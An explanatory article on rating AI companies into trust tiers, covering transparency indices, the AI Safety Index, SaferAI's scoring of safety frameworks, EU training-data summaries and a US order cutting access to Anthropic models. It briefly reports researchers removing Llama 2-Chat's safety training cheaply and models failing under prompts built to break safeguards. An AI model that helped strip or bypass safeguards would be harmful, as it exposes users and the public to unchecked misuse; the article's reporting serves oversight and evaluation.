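# Classifying AI providers into trust tiers: criteria, promotion and demotion

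## What a trust tier says about an AI provider

A trust tier is one of a few ranked classes into which a rater sorts companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company's tier affects how far others may rely on it. A ministry with three tiers might let its staff put confidential files into top-tier products, allow only public documents in middle-tier products, and block bottom-tier products on its network. Credit ratings work in much the same way. A pension fund's rules may let it hold only bonds above a certain grade.

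No official scheme sorts AI companies into trust tiers. As of late 2026, there are indices, scorecards, proposals for audits and a few government decisions, each of which does part of what such a scheme would do.

Trust tiers are meant to help outsiders who cannot easily judge an AI provider for themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's name for a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so discount every seller's claims. A company that pays for safety teams and outside testing cannot charge more for them. Publishing a model's weaknesses may even cost it money, because regulators, plaintiffs and competitors can use the information, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids this risk. Investors also struggle to judge providers. In a 2026 survey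 of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A credible tier would save buyers and investors from each having to investigate the same provider.

### Providers and hosts

A provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others, while a host only runs a model that another company developed. Hosts can exist because some providers release open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, published as files that anyone can download, run and inspect. For example, a cloud firm is a host if it downloads a model from the French provider Mistral and rents out access to it.

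The provider chose the training data, decided whether to test the model, and shaped what it refuses to do. Whoever runs the model sees what users type into it. When the provider also runs the model, the user must trust one company both not to misuse the data and to return proper answers, as ekr (2026) points out in a working draft on AI security policy. Running the model on one's own machines is somewhat safer, but a model may still behave maliciously if untrustworthy people trained it. A customer who uses the model through a separate hosting company must trust both companies, but the provider's tier doesn't cover the host.

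A trust tier may not cover the model itself. Hosts and others can alter open-weight models, and Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety test of the original does not carry over to altered copies. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

### What a trust tier is not

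Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The result is a raw score for each model. To turn such scores into a trust tier, someone has to combine the evidence on a provider's models, choose the cut-offs between tiers, and decide what customers may do at each tier. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, comes closer because it gives letter grades to companies. But a grade such as C+ has no consequences unless a reader decides that it should, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how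 safely individual models perform in production.

**A risk class for a model.** *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines categories of expected harm, each with precautions fixed in advance. Its illustrative labels run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", so a higher class is worse. The class belongs to a system, which may move between classes from before training until after release. It does not measure how careful the provider is, since a careful company can build a dangerous model and a careless one may have only weak models. Anthropic, the American provider of the Claude models, released its Mythos model in April 2026 only to a handful of trusted organisations because of what it could do with software vulnerabilities (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic had the highest grade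 in the AI Safety Index.

A trust tier classifies the company selling a model, whereas a tier of customer access classifies the people and organisations using it. In the customer-access scheme that Toh and Jain propose, anyone may use systems for learning, even anonymously; researchers and developers register to use stronger ones; and only vetted organisations may use the most capable.

One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, by how much confidence an audit of an AI company gives. A very thorough audit can give great confidence that a provider's practices are poor.

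### Three questions behind one word

People who ask whether they can trust an AI provider may want to know whether it manages dangerous capabilities well, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They may also be asking whether the product behaves as described, or whether somebody could use the supply of the product, or the data that passes through it, to harm them. The ranking of providers depends on which question is asked.

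In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave the Chinese providers Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai an F for Risk Assessment, which covers whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and lets independent experts test a model before release. But both got a C- for Current Harms, which rests largely on how models perform on safety benchmarks.

Meta's grades run the other way, with D+ for Risk Assessment and D- for Current Harms, so it ranks below two companies on product behaviour despite comfortably beating them overall. A school choosing a chatbot and an official worried about bioweapons would have good reason to rank these three companies differently. The Current Harms grades are only a rough guide to behaviour because they also cover privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use. Benchmarks are limited too, because a product's behaviour depends partly on who is using it. In Stanford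 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate safety benchmark in ordinary use, but every model in the comparison did worse when testers wrote prompts designed to break its safeguards.

The top-ranked providers look weakest on supply. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Any hospital or bank that had built on Fable 5 lost it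 overnight because of a government decision that neither it nor Anthropic controlled. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Similar restrictions later reached OpenAI, which ranks second in the index.

Mistral came last of the nine companies in the same index. It told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify. A customer who has downloaded a model keeps it, whatever Mistral or any government does next. Toh and Jain treat this as a danger for frontier models, since a developer cannot monitor, patch or revoke a model that others have already downloaded. Open weights therefore count in a provider's favour on supply and against it on dangerous capabilities. Giving each provider a single tier means settling that trade-off for everybody. Separate tiers for separate uses seem to reflect it more accurately, though they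 make the scheme harder to read.

### Who grades providers today

Raters publish their assessments for different purposes. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in a two-page summary that its index aims to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies feel reputational pressure to improve. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is written more for the companies themselves. A safety framework is a provider's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached. The paper scores these policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of its 780 scores comes with the supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Buyers can use scorecards for AI models, such as the one Sima (2025) presented in *Announcing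 RiskRubric.ai*. Governments can go further and issue an exclusion order, which bars a provider's products from some or all public work.

| Who grades | What they look at | What they do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | How much providers disclose (the Foundation Model Transparency Index) | Publish scores and follow the average from year to year |
| Advocacy groups | Safety practices across six domains (Future of Life Institute) | Publish letter grades to create pressure |
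| Non-profit raters | Published safety frameworks (SaferAI) | Publish a ranking and share evidence with other raters |
| Governments | Threats to national security (the US Defense and Commerce Departments) | Restrict purchases or access, sometimes until the provider accepts conditions |
| Buyers | Individual models, with scorecards such as RiskRubric.ai | Choose what to use |

These schemes are separate, and none has general authority over the others or over the market, though they do borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute, for example, takes its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence from SaferAI, but its own panel does the scoring. The schemes share no common scale, and no body could settle a disagreement between them. In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and in July the institute ranked it first. Neither judgement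 refutes the other, because the department and the institute's panel of safety researchers were assessing different things.

### From verifiable behaviour to a tier

Much of the thinking behind these schemes goes back to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a short article in *Science* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). By 2019, more than 80 organisations had published AI ethics principles, but it was often unclear how anyone would carry them out or check them. In response, the article proposed that developers who deserve trust should be able to earn it through behaviour that outsiders can verify. Users, employees, investors, courts and regulators could then act on the difference between trustworthy developers and others.

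The article describes seven mechanisms. Four change what developers do:

- red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- audit trails, the records that let someone reconstruct later how a developer built a system;
- methods for explaining a model's outputs;
- techniques for training on data without exposing it.

The other three, which give outsiders a reason and a means to investigate, are third-party audits, bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incident reports. A developer often cannot publish the proof of its claims because the proof contains private user data, but an auditor can examine it and vouch for the claims. Avin and colleagues add that people must trust the auditor and that a failed audit must have real consequences. They see a collective action problem in incident sharing, since no company wants to report its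 own failures while its competitors stay silent.

They also distinguish trust in an artefact, which rests mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people or institutions, which also depends on motives and integrity. Later schemes tend to blur this distinction, and the article itself leaves motives mostly outside the scope of its mechanisms. That is a sizeable omission for anyone worried about supply or data, because an audit trail of how a company trained a model last year cannot show what the company or its government will want next year.

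The article proposes no grades, but several of its mechanisms have since become indicators (single questions about a provider that a rater scores). The AI Safety Index has indicators for bug bounties, independent review of safety evaluations and serious-incident reporting. Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, who co-wrote the article, sit on the seven-person panel that graded the 2026 edition.

To turn such indicators into a tier, a rater collects evidence and decides how much of it to check and how much to accept as self-attestation, a provider's own statement that no outsider has verified. The rater then scores the indicators, combines the scores, and applies cut-offs to the total to assign a tier, perhaps along with minimum requirements that a provider must meet whatever its other scores. When the evidence changes, the rater revises the result and may promote or demote the provider. Some schemes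 may benefit from a buffer, a gap between the score for entering a tier and the score for losing it, so that small changes do not move a provider back and forth between tiers.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much of this chain. Institute staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent out a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The panel graded each domain, and the institute averaged the grades into a letter. The index is published twice a year, and in the latest edition xAI fell from a D to an F. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

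In the Fable 5 case, the US Commerce Department imposed a consequence immediately, with no published score or criteria. DW reported that the department lifted it after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and fixing them. A trust tier needs both a score based on criteria and a consequence, and errors in the score affect the consequence. For example, a provider might get a point on an indicator for an unchecked claim, pass a cut-off because of that point, and start receiving a ministry's confidential files.

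## Grading disclosure and documented training

The easiest evidence for a rater to collect is what a provider publishes about itself. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT started in 2023, grades providers on these disclosures. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third edition, from December 2025. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but there seem to be no newer scores. The models in that edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, were flagships in May 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

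### How a provider wins a point

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the provider releases it. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, the rules for using it and what the provider monitors after release.

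The team asked 23 companies to each complete a report on their flagship model, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six others itself, using their public documents, because it considered those companies too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score. One of them said it does not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

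The team also ran an AI agent over the same public sources for the six reports it wrote itself. On average, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed material that they had found on 8. The final reports combined both searches. Still, if specialists can overlook that much published information, a score of zero may sometimes mean only that nobody found the information.

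Two team members scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to make a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19.

One of the training-data indicators is "data language composition". To earn the point, a provider must list every language that makes up at least 1% of its text data, give the shares to two significant figures, and briefly describe how it identified the languages. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* reproduces IBM's answer for its Granite models: 80% English, 2.3% French, 2.1% Spanish and so on, with 6.9% unidentified. IBM says it used a dataset's own language labels where they existed and public language-detection tools elsewhere.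 IBM gets the point because its answer meets each condition. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral a zero on the same indicator and quotes a company help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

IBM would have earned the same point if only half of its data had been in English, because the scorers check whether an answer is specific enough. It would also have earned the point if the 80% figure were wrong, because the answer is self-attested and the scorers had no access to the data.

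A provider can also win points by stating that it does not do something. IBM got five points for saying that it uses no customer data for training and acquired no new human-written data. It got another for explaining how it pays the firms that license data to it, even though it said its contract with one of them forbids disclosure. A provider can win the point for the indicator on data workers' pay and protection by admitting that it does not know. These rules make sense for measuring openness, but a provider that published very low wages would score as well as one that published good ones.

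### The 2025 scores

| Provider | Score | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report | Flagship's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | IBM | Open |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Writer | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | AI21 Labs | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team | Closed |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Google | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Amazon | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | OpenAI | Closed |
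| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team | Open |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Meta | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team | Closed |

Wan and colleagues divide the companies into a top group of three averaging 78, a middle group of seven averaging 36, and a bottom group of three averaging 15. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition of the index. The Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose. They say the partnerships did not affect the results.

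Providers disclose least about training data and computing power. The average score is 15% on the five indicators covering data properties such as size and languages, and eight of the 13 companies score zero on them. Midjourney and Mistral received none of the 34 upstream points. Providers disclose much more about usage rules and terms of service, which they need for legal reasons anyway.

Open weights are a poor guide to openness about training. The five providers with open-weight flagship models score higher on average than the others, but IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. Anyone can download and study a DeepSeek model without learning what text DeepSeek trained it on.

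The type of customer seems to matter more. The four providers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask what went into it. If they are right, buyers can get more disclosure by demanding it.

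### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Stanford HAI titled its announcement of the 2025 result *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* but noted that the criteria had changed.

Most of the fall comes from the team scoring a different set of companies. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers average 21.5, which lowers the overall average by more than 8 points. The five companies that left the index had averaged over 60 in 2024, and losing them lowers it by roughly another 3 points.

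The remaining 5 or 6 points do not measure secrecy alone either. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 are new. Some changes made points harder to win. For example, a provider could once win a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to win, such as requiring a provider to name only its five largest data sources of each kind. The team also had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024.

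There is better evidence of decline in cases where a company stopped answering a question that it had answered before:

- AI21 Labs reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or part of a word) and gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped reporting its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
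- Meta had published the categories of harmful behaviour that it trained Llama 2 to avoid. It did not do so for Llama 4, and it released no technical report for that model.

A customer choosing between current products knows less than a customer did a year earlier, although these companies did not withdraw the old information, since the two editions cover different models. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

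Any scheme that would demote a provider for becoming less open therefore needs a core of indicators that stay the same from year to year, and nine is a small number for that purpose.

### What a documented training pipeline contains

A training pipeline is the series of steps from raw data to a finished model. IBM's account is the fullest of the 13, so it is a good test of how much an outsider can check even when a provider answers every question.

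Stanford CRFM records that IBM trained on public collections such as FineWeb, pages collected by a web crawler called IBMCrawlerBot, and data licensed from four named organisations. Outsiders can download the public collections, website owners can look for the crawler in their server logs, and any of the four organisations could contradict IBM if it misdescribed their dealings. None of these checks would reveal a source that IBM had left out. IBM is the only one of the 13 providers to name its licensed sources, although the press has reported licensing deals by several others.

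IBM describes eight data-processing steps, which include removing code without a permissive licence, dropping pages from a blocklist of pirate and harmful sites, deleting duplicates and filtering out abusive text. It has published its data-preparation toolkit, so an outsider can try similar filters on public data and see what they remove. Only someone with access to IBM's own data can tell whether IBM applied the steps to all of it. IBM says that one independent firm, Schellman, has had such access, as part of an audit for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The index awards a point for naming a firm with access, regardless of what that firm found.

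Many developers also train on synthetic data, which is generated by another model. IBM names five models it used for this, including two from Mistral and one from Microsoft, and says their outputs helped teach Granite reasoning, instruction-following and harmlessness. This matters to a rater because a model can pick up errors and habits from the models it learns from. Seven of the 13 providers disclose which models theirs derives from. Outsiders can't easily establish undisclosed borrowing, since two models may also give similar answers because they learned from the same web pages.

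The compute figures allow a rough check. IBM estimates that the final training run of its Granite 3.0 8B model took 5.66 × 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³,

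which is within 2% of IBM's figure. So the numbers are consistent with one another, though IBM could have worked out one from the other. The final run is also only a small part of the total. Across the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, IBM reports 5.30 × 10²⁴ operations, more than nine times as many. Apart from IBM, only Writer discloses either kind of figure.

After the main training run, developers train a model further on selected examples and feedback to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These later stages are among the most important parts of the pipeline for a rater interested in safety. According to Wan and colleagues, only about half of the providers disclose the stages of training and their objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM has released code that lets others train and run its model.

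None of the 13 adequately discloses how much the training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a model scored well because it could solve the problems or because the answers were in its training data.

### What providers must publish under EU law

European law now makes part of this documentation compulsory. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that one aim of the summary is to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

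The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum content of these summaries. The template has sections on the model and the size of its training data, the data sources, and data processing. Providers that collect data from the web must also list the domains that supplied the most data. Soon after the template came out, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear how to calculate the "top 10 percent" of domains, since the rule might apply to each type of content separately or to all content together.

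According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Many providers did little during that first year. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries by March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that providers were stalling, each waiting for another to publish first.

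Disclosure increased around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in early August, only one of them from a Chinese provider. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which has since grown to 80 summaries. It now includes OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as the Chinese providers ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The legal duty was the same throughout, so the prospect of fines seems to have caused much of the increase.

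Most of the summaries are mediocre. The lab grades each one for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. Only the small developer Pleias earns an A+ for both. In August the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawls, although the template asks for them. Most providers mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so nobody can look up which pages went into the model. Microsoft writes that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did.

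Mistral had refused to discuss its training datasets at all, but because of the law it now has summaries for five models on the list. The summaries are rather vague, and each gets a C for both transparency and usefulness. In August the lab noted that Mistral still did not identify its crawler.

The lab also lists 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, need a summary but do not seem to have one. They include IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2 and Writer's Palmyra X5, even though IBM and Writer top the transparency index and Writer's score of 72 was for Palmyra X5. The lab may have failed to find the documents, since summaries are often hard to locate (OpenAI puts its own on a general help page about the AI Act). But it would be unwise to assume that a provider with an excellent voluntary report has also met its legal duties.

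### How much disclosure should count

The total score is a poor measure of safety because every indicator has the same weight. A provider gets as much credit for disclosing how much water a training run used as for publishing the threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI is one of four providers that evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results with it. Writer is not, yet it came second, 37 points ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI gets 60% of the points for risks and 80% of those for mitigations, while Writer gets 40% on both. Writer leads overall largely because it discloses far more about how it built its model, including every indicator on compute, where OpenAI gets no points. A ministry worried about dangerous capabilities could easily rank these two in the wrong order if it relied on the total score.

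Scores also depend on who writes the report. The seven providers that wrote their own reports average 54, while the six whose reports were written by the index team average 25. Some of this gap reflects a real difference in openness. To estimate how much, Wan and colleagues compared the groups on six indicators that the team could score without the company's help, because they depend on something already public, such as open weights or a change log. Providers that wrote their own reports met an average of 4.6 of the six, and the others met 3.5. That gap is much narrower than the gap in total scores, so a good deal of the advantage seems to come from the effort of preparing the report.

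This would be a serious problem if a tier's cut-off depended on the total score. If a middle tier began at 40, Google would enter with 41 and Amazon would miss it with 39, even though the average provider gained almost 10 points just by corresponding with the scorers.

Providers also have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with poor safety. Google told the index team that exact compute figures could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Copyright holders are suing several providers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, so disclosing sources candidly can be expensive. Wan and colleagues reply that IBM won every upstream point, which suggests that opacity is largely a choice. I find the comparison only partly convincing, because IBM has less to lose by describing an 8-billion-parameter model, whose cost it put at about $10 million,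 than Google has by describing Gemini. Still, security cannot justify all of the secrecy, since Google and Anthropic both disclose how they protect their model weights from theft, a more obviously sensitive subject than the languages in a dataset.

The main argument for grading disclosure is that outsiders can check very little about a provider without disclosure. To judge whether a provider tested for the right risks, an auditor needs to see which risks the provider considered. A website owner cannot block a crawler without knowing its name. Public statements also give former employees, suppliers and regulators something definite to contradict if the statements are false.

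Grading companies on disclosure can also lead them to disclose more. In 2024, when companies first wrote their own reports for the index, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The 2025 edition had a similar effect on disclosure about security. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the White House to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. Partly because the index covers these measures, 8 of the 13 companies in it now disclose them.

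These arguments support requiring particular disclosures more than ranking providers by total score. For the upper tiers, a rater could require a few disclosures that let others check the provider's claims: the results of risk tests before release, the names of the outside testers, the models a new model is derived from, and the overlap between training data and tests. On the 2025 evidence, the last requirement would exclude all 13 providers from those tiers, so a rater would have to phase it in.

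## Grading safety research, safety frameworks and governance

A provider can disclose every detail of its training data and still run few tests for dangerous capabilities. Several raters therefore grade what companies do, or promise to do, about severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest. SaferAI, a French non-profit, now grades only companies' safety frameworks, and researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford have checked whether companies kept their promises to the White House.

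### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute picked the nine companies in the July 2026 edition by their rank on the Arena leaderboard of AI models and their continued investment in new models, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The edition doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon, so a buyer comparing those two needs another source.

The 37 indicators belong to six domains:

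- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, and access for outside testers before release.
- **Current Harms** (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- **Safety Frameworks** (4): how the company's published policy identifies, measures and treats severe risks, and who is responsible.
- **Existential Safety** (4): plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
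- **Governance & Accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information Sharing** (10): openness about how models should behave, incident reporting, and lobbying on safety laws.

The institute used public documents and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Staff sorted the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain and sent these to the panel's seven experts, who graded only the domains they knew well.

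The experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, using a fixed standard rather than comparing the companies with each other. Indicators had no set weights within a domain, so one expert could base a governance grade mainly on whistleblowing and another mainly on legal structure. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

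| Provider | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
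| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Scores seem to be rounded down to the nearest letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its grade on the scorecard is C, although the grade is C+ in the report's text.

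### What the grades reflect

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in every domain. Their lead is smallest in Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is much larger in Risk Assessment.

Even the leaders' testing has large gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing that finishes this late can protect customers, but it can't prevent harm from earlier use inside the company.

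Existential Safety has the lowest grades. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three leaders, which scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

In governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers also compared policies with conduct. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable as written but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company.

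### Objections to the index

The institute has to take companies' official reports as true, so it tries to limit the resulting errors by choosing indicators for which public evidence shows differences between companies. For example, it does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose enough information. It also uses press investigations to find facts that companies would not volunteer.

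That works best for companies that journalists watch closely. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the reviewers had no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Some thought this left little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the clean record. A company with no critics in the press may be well run, or its staff may be afraid to talk.

Another objection is that the reviewers bring their own views about which risks matter. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, chose the panel, and gave Existential Safety a sixth of the overall grade. Its website quotes one reviewer, David Krueger, as saying that "AI companies' lack of progress towards credible AI Safety plans is scandalous." A company that considers loss of control far-fetched will not expect him to be sympathetic to its position.

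The institute accepts that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements. It defends the Existential Safety domain by arguing that leading researchers consider planning for such risks urgent and that the main governance frameworks omit it. The panellists do not all lean the same way. One complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and neglect existing harms, including deaths. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a company's grade.

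Two of the Information Sharing indicators are hard to defend as measures of safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A careful company could reject that policy. A ministry using the index to set tiers would be better off ignoring both indicators.

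### Scoring safety frameworks criterion by criterion

SaferAI's method leaves much less to individual reviewers' discretion. It examines safety frameworks, which mostly consist of rules that require the provider to have certain safeguards in place if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features the frameworks share, such as conditions for halting development and timetables for testing.

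*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had made the same promise but published nothing.

The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models risks. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and the thresholds that trigger action. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Each criterion has a checklist, and the possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as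 "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's scores from an earlier round in July 2025, shows how the weights work. On decision-making, Anthropic got 25% for naming people responsible for each risk, 0% for having a management risk committee, 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and 75% for its procedures after an incident. The four criteria have equal weight, so the average is

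(25 + 0 + 75 + 75) / 4 ≈ 44%.

Decision-making makes up a quarter of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total. Each of the four decision-making criteria is therefore worth 1/64 of the total, so an exemplary risk committee would have raised Anthropic's overall score by only about 1.6 percentage points.

| Provider | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall score |
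|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
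| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

### Where the frameworks are strong and weak

Companies score highest on their rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where nine of the 12 get at least 50%. Some also score very well on single criteria. Anthropic, for example, gets 100% for specifying how often it will run its tests, because it bases the intervals on both elapsed time and increases in computing power.

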